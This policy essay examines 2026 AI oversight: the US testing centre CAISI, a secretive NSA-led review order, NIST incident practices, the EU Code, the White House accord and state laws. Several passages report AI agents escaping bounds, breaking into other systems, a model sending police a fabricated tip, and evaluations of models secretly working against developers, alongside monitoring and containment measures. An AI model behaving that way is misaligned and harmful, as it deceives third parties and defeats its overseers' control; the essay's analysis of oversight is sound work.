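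The government has sometimes worked closely with companies before a release. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. In June, officials had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the models returned to the market. The Anthropic case is weak evidence about voluntary testing, because the government had already put export controls on both models.

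### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the second American scheme. As set out in the Federal Register, it works in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability and after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
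3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports have often described them as a period before public release. The public might have to wait longer. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the scheme.

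The order creates no licence, so without breaking it a developer can decline to ask for a designation, withhold a model after receiving one, or release a model despite the government's objections. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. Companies that take part can expect harder questions about how they designed, trained and tested their models.

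The scheme covers much less than CAISI's agreements do, and different officials are in charge of it.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | New models from developers that have signed | Models that the NSA's director designates |
| Dangers | National security risks, including hacking and biological weapons | Advanced hacking ability |
| Government access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
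| What the public sees | No model assessments since the White House halted them in June 2026 | Benchmark and threshold are classified |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

CAISI does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, which makes CAISI's broader agreements more important.

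Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would miss a dangerous model, and one set too low would keep ordinary models in government hands for weeks unnecessarily.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, but the Defense Department pays for much of the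 centres' work, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, which would set out the scheme's detailed rules on matters such as confidentiality, protection against disloyal insiders and the treatment of companies' trade secrets. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

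The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, with good reason. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worried the Americans most. The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" a document to everyone. The official was stating the policy more than giving a reason for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,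 a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages, but asked to see the standards, structure and process. It warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and make regulatory capture easier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed a day later that the text was still unpublished. In October, Liu was still asking for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

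The episode does not prove capture. Three large companies commented on the draft before others saw it, which gave them an opportunity to shape the rules, but no evidence has emerged that they weakened a provision or asked for secrecy. The White House said it was also talking to "many more" companies. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the draft with the final text and read the companies' comments. Secrecy prevents this, so the three companies also lose the best way to show they did nothing wrong.

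Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint about unequal access to the rules. A company that knows the rules can plan for a review months before a launch, hire people with security clearances and keep to its timetable, while one that doesn't may discover late in the process that its model needs attention. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that some critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

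Members of Congress have asked for a more permanent arrangement. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that evaluating frontier models properly requires a statute. It also asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to test the models, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still have to keep some results secret, but courts, journalists and legislators can usually question one more easily than they can question an intelligence service.

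### Who controls the American testers?

CAISI depends on companies for access to models and on politicians for almost everything else. Its annual budget is about $10 million, while four developers each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. With so little money, the centre must choose between testing more models and testing a few thoroughly, and it will struggle to match the salaries that developers pay.

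It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and forced him out within days, according to Claims Journal (2026). Some officials believed the White House was acting on its quarrel with Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. It was fair to ask whether Burns would go easy on his former employer, but the administration could have addressed that by keeping him away from Anthropic's models. If it removed him because of the quarrel, it gave every later director a reason to consider which companies the president likes.

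CAISI's public work stopped in June. Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the executive order (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The sources also said that the White House had ordered CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. Reuters had found the page missing from the government's website that month. CAISI continued to test models internally.

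The Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research, although the deadline for the new framework had passed at the start of August and members of Congress had begun asking that month why nothing was being published. A short pause might have been reasonable while agencies decided which findings were too sensitive to publish. By comparison, the American car-safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI never had the power to set binding standards, so publication was its main way to pressure a company that ignored a warning.

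OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and told officials that its powers should be preserved. A company that had captured its tester to weaken it would hardly ask the government to strengthen it, but OpenAI's position could still be self-interested. Analysts told the Journal that national security officials might judge a model risky and slow its launch, and companies may prefer a civilian agency that they know and that cannot stop a launch. OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that it did not want CAISI to disappear, but little evidence about whether it would support a CAISI with the power to block a release.

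White House influence over the centre grew during the year. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about informal reporting to the White House, for its 8 November article, did not describe anyone altering a finding.

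Cairncross lost his own job later that month, when Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said he had lacked the credentials for the role. A centre that depends on informal arrangements with particular officials has to rebuild them whenever one of those officials leaves.

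A White House official justified the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions are made. A finding that reaches the president's advisers within hours may be more useful than one that spends weeks moving between departments. The move may also help CAISI get the larger budget it clearly needs, since people close to power tend to get more money.

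These benefits do not require secrecy or political control over findings. CAISI could brief the White House every day and still publish a summary of each test once the company had fixed the faults. The risk is greatest when a result is inconvenient, such as when a model from a company the president favours fails a test shortly before a launch he has praised. An official who reports informally to the White House has no written rule to cite if asked for a milder conclusion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that decisions with such large public consequences should be explained in public. Larger budgets, a permanent director and a return to publishing would be good signs that the centre's closer ties to the White House were helping, but so far it has none of them.

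The administration has also left CAISI's purpose unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them, and few private evaluators can work with classified knowledge. But companies can refuse CAISI testing too, so the government's main advantages are its classified knowledge and its public authority. The government loses much of that authority when it stops publishing.

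### Britain's institute and New York's alternative

UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, so it can afford more specialists and computing power than CAISI and can keep testing several models at once. It still publishes findings about particular models, so outside scientists can criticise its methods, and companies face some embarrassment if they ignore the findings.

More money has not made the British institute independent of the companies. A developer that disliked its reports could answer more slowly or offer less access next time, so the institute has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes. It isn't fully protected from politicians either, since ministers can change its emphasis, as they did in 2025. The practical difference is that the British government has let its testers speak publicly.

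New York is trying to test models without depending on developers' consent. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. The researchers do not work for the developers, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. From January 2027 a state law will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This will give the scientists more information, but they still will not be able to examine a model before its release.

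## Who writes the safety standards that developers follow?

CAISI's testers look for dangers in a model a company has already built. Safety standards cover the rest of the company's work, such as how it guards the weights, watches its agents during training and reports accidents. Companies wrote most of the early standards themselves.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous abilities its models might develop and the protections it would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each company wrote its own document, now called a safety framework, and could change it at will. At a summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, in a text they had agreed with the British and South Korean governments. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 committed its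 signatories to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, though not to publish it in full. Two months later California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish theirs.

Company staff first wrote the rule, followed by officials and companies together, then experts chosen by the European Commission, and finally legislators. Companies still write their own frameworks. California's law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the security of the weights and tests for catastrophic risks, but each developer decides how much danger it will accept. It can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

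### Why drafters start from company practice

Few officials have trained a frontier model, so they cannot easily tell which precautions work, and the companies are not always sure either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, admitted in its guidance on outside assessment that the field was "relatively nascent" and that assessors structured their research inconsistently because they had no technical standards. If drafters copy what a company already does, they at least know that it can be done.

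The drawback of basing a rule on what companies already do is that it may require nothing new. Suppose five developers keep records of what their agents do for 10, 30, 30, 60 and 180 days. A rule requiring 30 days would change the conduct of only one company, although it would also stop the others from dropping below 30 later. A rule requiring 180 days would change the conduct of four, and the fifth would already have shown that it was feasible. A rule requiring a year would change the conduct of all five, but nobody would know what it would cost or whether it would work. Drafters who want a rule that is both workable and demanding should therefore copy the most careful company rather than the typical one, although the typical companies will object.

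Developers now follow standards from four main sources, which differ in who took part and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| | Who settled the text | How open the drafting was | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 incident practices | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Large workshop, then comments from a consortium task group | No penalty, unless a law, contract or court adopts them |
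| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | Nearly 1,000 participants and three published drafts | It must show another way of obeying the AI Act |
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Text published after signing | No legal penalty |
| State laws | Legislators and governors | Public bills and amendments | Civil penalties |

### The October 2026 incident practices

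More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society joined NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST then planned a narrower group for its work on agents, Task Group 8 of its consortium, for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Its members commented on the practices before publication.

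The ten practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. Before a training run, a developer should give its agents only the access their task needs and route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its defences. During the run, it should plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays out of bounds, and keep its monitoring system where agents cannot tamper with it. After an incident, it should stop similar agents, preserve the weights and logs, and rebuild its systems from clean copies. National Law Review adds that developers can replay the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. They should also avoid retraining the model in ways that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect.

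Much of this is ordinary computer security. ExecutiveGov notes that the practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for handling cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's own experience of testing models. Adopting even familiar practices can take considerable work for companies that have not been following them. In some of Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

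That example comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, in which an executive of the security firm Mitiga argues that the practices favor developers. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party, and none of those victims belonged to the document's main audience, those who train or evaluate agents. The definition of a control incident also excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat the agent's actions in those cases as instructed.

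His firm has a commercial interest in worried customers, and the practices do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. But they set no firm deadline, and his examples suggest one might matter. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. A deadline would not have helped there, though better monitoring might have.

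The checklist for capture gives a mixed result. Government staff set the terms, but the organisations that train agents got a second chance to comment, which most workshop participants did not. An investigator would need the earlier draft and those organisations' comments to learn whether they softened anything. The weakest point is that the practices let the developer decide whether to start or resume a training run, although they also recommend independent auditors. According to The Vanguard USA, the developer should go ahead only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

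Courts may eventually make the practices harder to ignore. Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's consortium, expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. If she is right, a developer that let an agent escape would have to explain in court why it skipped a precaution that three federal agencies recommended.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets out broad duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, must assess and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice details how developers can carry out these duties.

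The EU's AI Office began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024 and put 13 independent experts in charge, including Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants registered, among them developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

Participants did not have equal access. Developers had separate workshops with the experts, and two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that civil society had far fewer chances to argue its position. The experts had a legitimate reason to meet the developers separately, because only the developers could explain whether a proposed test would work on their models. But those meetings also let developers argue for weaker duties without anyone present to contradict them.

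Some duties became narrower. The March 2025 draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. The final Code requires developers to have independent outside evaluators examine a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal, because the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. The second step in proving capture would be to show that these changes left the public worse off, and the third would be to show that companies caused them.

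Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Meta must still follow the law even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in some other way, and can expect more questions. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and it can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a promise in the Code, but the broken promise may help to show that the company broke the act. For models on the market before August 2025,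 developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Of the four routes, this one gives a public body the most power to refuse, but it is less open about results. Developers send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk. The public gets at most summaries, so outsiders have to trust the office to notice a weak report.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 asks each company for four layers of control:

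- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other layers.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, which sets no danger level at which a company must stop. The companies themselves are to meet and "establish standards and best practices". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met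 Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord's text supports Amodei's reading, because it allows that turning the four layers into law may later make sense.

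On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA, which quoted a White House statement. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

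The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But that deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor can therefore report that a company followed its own rules without judging whether the rules were any good. Common standards, written with people from outside the industry, would largely solve this problem.

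OpenAI had already chosen outside evaluators in November. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said that their work would support its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Each has its own task:

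| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success |
| Transluce | Gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training |
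| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outsiders early versions of GPT-5 so that they could test its abilities in areas such as hacking and deception. Testing early versions goes much deeper than testing a finished model, because an evaluator that can follow a training run may see a fault appear and learn whether the company fixed it or merely hid it.

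OpenAI still chose the four organisations, and ITPro's report on the agreements does not mention who pays them. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's earlier terms, assessors received money or subsidised computing power whether or not their results were favourable. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Even an evaluator with a fixed fee may soften its criticism if it hopes to work with the company again.

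Publication matters at least as much as payment. The earlier terms let assessors publish, but OpenAI reviewed drafts to remove confidential or dangerous details. That is reasonable if someone outside the company can settle disputes over what counts as confidential. OpenAI has promised further reports under the new agreements. Goodfire will also publish its discoveries, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If evaluators could also tell the public when OpenAI had withheld a passage, readers would have much better reason to trust the rest of the report.

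The accord is weak on almost every item of the checklist. The companies set the detailed terms, choose the auditors and decide how to respond to them, and no public body can block a release or penalize a missed deadline. Companies could easily capture the accord, but they would gain little by it because the accord has so little force. The greater danger is that legislators will accept it instead of passing a law.

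### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and protect employees who warn of serious dangers. They must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

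The definition of such an incident is narrow. It includes, for example, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody might not count.

SB 53 replaced a far stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and would have required annual independent audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and State Senator Scott Wiener used it when he wrote SB 53. One draft of SB 53 still required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

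Anthropic backed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI, by contrast, asked California in an August 2025 letter to Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. That would have spared companies duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement, which a company can leave and the public cannot read in full, replace a legal duty.

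New York's RAISE Act changed even more after legislators voted on it. The version they passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. They kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

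A critic could make a serious case for capture here by arguing that the public needs a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and showing that the final law lacks one. But Hochul may have had good reasons for the change, because similar rules in two large states save every developer money and "unreasonable risk" is hard to define before an accident. The case would depend on what companies asked of Hochul's office between June and December. State legislatures publish successive versions of their bills, which makes changes like this much easier to find than changes to the federal testing framework.

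Illinois's law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which California had left out, in addition to safety frameworks and incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. Audits had become easier for developers to accept by 2026 because the leading ones were already inviting outsiders to examine their models. The law can still change their conduct if it lets auditors examine things a company would rather not show them.

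Two other California bills concern the auditors themselves. As originally written in 2025, SB 813, the OpenAI-backed bill on approving evaluators, offered certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a valuable reward for volunteering, but left injured people with less protection. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct, so auditors would have had more to lose than their clients.

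State law does better on the checklist than the accord because someone outside the company can enforce it. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But state officials cannot inspect most of what a developer does, and under SB 53 they learn about it mainly from documents the developer writes.

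### The Senate bill blocked in September

On the day that Trump and the six companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety reviews. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The procedure involves no recorded vote, so the result does not show how many senators supported the bill. Its sponsors were three Democrats, Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

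There is little evidence that the accord displaced a law, though the timing might suggest it. Cruz had been backing a separate bipartisan bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, so he did not oppose every federal rule. Warner thought that bill relied too much on disclosing incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident", he told Reuters in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider talks between the parties had stalled by the morning of the signing.

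Warner had proposed a tougher arrangement earlier in the year. Under his Secure A.I. Development Act, a developer would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that refused would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At that minimum, a full year of fines would total $36.5 million, less than a thousandth of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion.

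## What do AI companies and security agencies give each other?

When AI companies work with the NSA, the Defense Department or the National Nuclear Security Administration, outsiders depend mostly on what the two sides choose to tell them. An intelligence agency usually cannot publish what it knows about a foreign attacker, and neither can a company it has briefed. NIST, by contrast, can publish a draft safety standard and invite anyone to object.

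The government is also a customer, and it may want an ability that a safety body would like to restrain. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is a danger for CAISI's testers to measure, but it is also a useful tool for the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks. Ordinary safeguards can also hinder the government's work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and advertised that they refused less often when working with classified material. An analyst studying a foreign weapons programme has good reason to want fewer refusals, but the same change would be dangerous in a public product.

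### Warnings about attackers

Developers can warn governments about attackers because they see what their customers type. In the Claude Code attacks of 2025, Anthropic could read the Chinese hackers' instructions to the model, which none of the victims could. It closed the accounts and informed the authorities. It has since promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence (its findings about who is attacking and how), according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

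Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account of the 2025 attacks. Its public report left out the technical traces that other security firms would need to look for the same group, such as the internet addresses the hackers used. The account also benefited Anthropic by making its model look powerful and the company look vigilant.

Governments, for their part, send companies warnings. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a better model's answers and so gains some of that model's abilities without stealing its weights. Because the agencies published the warning, a small developer could act on it as easily as OpenAI could. The warning also served the leading companies' commercial interests, since distillation helps competitors catch up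 cheaply. It could still be accurate, and developers can compare it with their own records of suspicious accounts, but the public cannot see the intelligence behind it.

### Protecting the weights

The best argument for working with security agencies is that a company probably cannot keep out a determined state by itself. Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026), a Greek news report, states that in late 2026 the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about level three on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. A company at level three should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level four it could also stop the routine operations of the most capable states, and at level five it could stop even those states' top-priority operations.

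A foreign intelligence service can bribe an AI company's engineer, tamper with equipment before delivery, or wait years for a mistake. A domestic security agency can tell the company which suppliers that service has penetrated and help vet employees. It can also test the company's defences by attacking them with the methods a state would use, and it doesn't need to keep a copy of the model weights to do any of this.

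Outsiders know very little about how much of this help companies receive. NIST has said that CAISI's specialists assist developers, but not what they fixed. The RAND rating is approximate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason not to publish their weak points. An independent auditor could still announce which level a company had reached without describing its defences.

### Detecting nuclear questions

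Anthropic's work with the NNSA, the nuclear stockpile agency, shows how the two sides can cooperate when neither can share its data with the other. The agency could not hand over weapon designs, and Anthropic had promised its customers privacy. So the NNSA listed signs that a conversation was about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy, leaving out anything too secret for Anthropic's engineers to see. Anthropic then used invented conversations to build and test a classifier.

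In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. False alarms are still a serious problem because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million nuclear conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier is right about 96% of the dangerous ones and 96% of the harmless ones. It would catch 96 dangerous conversations, but it would also flag 4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or nearly 40,000. Only about one flagged conversation in 418 would be dangerous.

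The real classifier may do much better, since Anthropic found no false alarms in one of its tests on invented conversations. Outsiders can check for false alarms by asking Claude harmless questions about reactors and seeing whether it answers. They cannot properly check whether the classifier catches dangerous questions, because they lack the NNSA's list and the secret knowledge needed to judge an answer. Another government laboratory could run that check and publish an overall error rate.

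The NNSA's work with AI companies is the easiest case to defend, because the agency and people who worry about AI safety both want to stop other people from building nuclear weapons. The agency had no obvious reason to want a chatbot that would help them do it.

### The defence contracts

The four defence contracts of 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. When the Defense Department announced OpenAI's award that June, it initially committed just under $2 million, and the company would receive the full sum only if the department kept spending. The agreement was for prototypes for both combat and office work.

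Critics worry that such revenue weakens a company's independence. Even if the whole $200 million were paid in a single year, it would be only 0.5% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion. For one with revenue of $1 billion, it would be 20%, and losing the customer would do serious financial harm. Large developers can therefore afford to lose the contract by refusing a military request. But the employees who serve the Pentagon may still argue its case inside the company, since their jobs depend on its business.

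Military use can also conflict with a company's own limits. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and normally enforce them partly by monitoring use. On a classified network, company staff may not be allowed to see what the customer asks. The company then has to rely on the contract, refusals trained into the model, and the customer's word. The customer may also reject the limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

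Anyone can read the award notices and the companies' published rules, but checking whether soldiers and analysts follow those rules requires people with security clearances, such as the Defense Department's inspector general or members of the congressional intelligence committees. These officials could report the number and type of violations without revealing any operation.

### A head start for defenders

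A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before any wide release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that the model could far outpace humans at finding and exploiting new flaws and was a main reason for the June executive order.

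Suppose defenders need 45 days to find a flaw, write a repair and install it, while attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they get the model. If everyone gets the model on the same day, systems are exposed for 45 days. Giving defenders access 30 days early cuts that to 15. If the partners chosen for early access make widely used software, all their users receive the repair too. A hospital that runs its own unusual software gains nothing unless it also gets early access.

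Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage, which is a reason for companies to publish how they choose them. Outsiders can inspect fixes once the makers release them and count how many the makers credit to a model, but they can't count the flaws that remain unfixed.

The vulnerability clearinghouse is meant to organise this work on a larger scale. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, under the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* describes a plan in which AI companies (or others using their models) test software, its makers write fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. An official told CNN that engineers from industry and government would decide together which flaws to fix first, so the companies would contribute staff as well as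 models (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

The government's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse may be most useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. If AI finds 1,000 genuine flaws in a month and a power company can safely install only 50 repairs, ranking the flaws helps the company more than finding more of them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), the experts thought the government's promises were overblown but agreed that the clearinghouse could help organisations set priorities.

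The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported. Warner's objection is strongest for the companies that would have to install the repairs. AI developers get good publicity from finding flaws, but a utility that repairs its systems bears the cost and the risk of a service interruption.

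Companies also want legal protection before they share what they know, because their lawyers will hesitate to report a flaw if the report could be used against the company in court. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out that the main protections came from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which at launch was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

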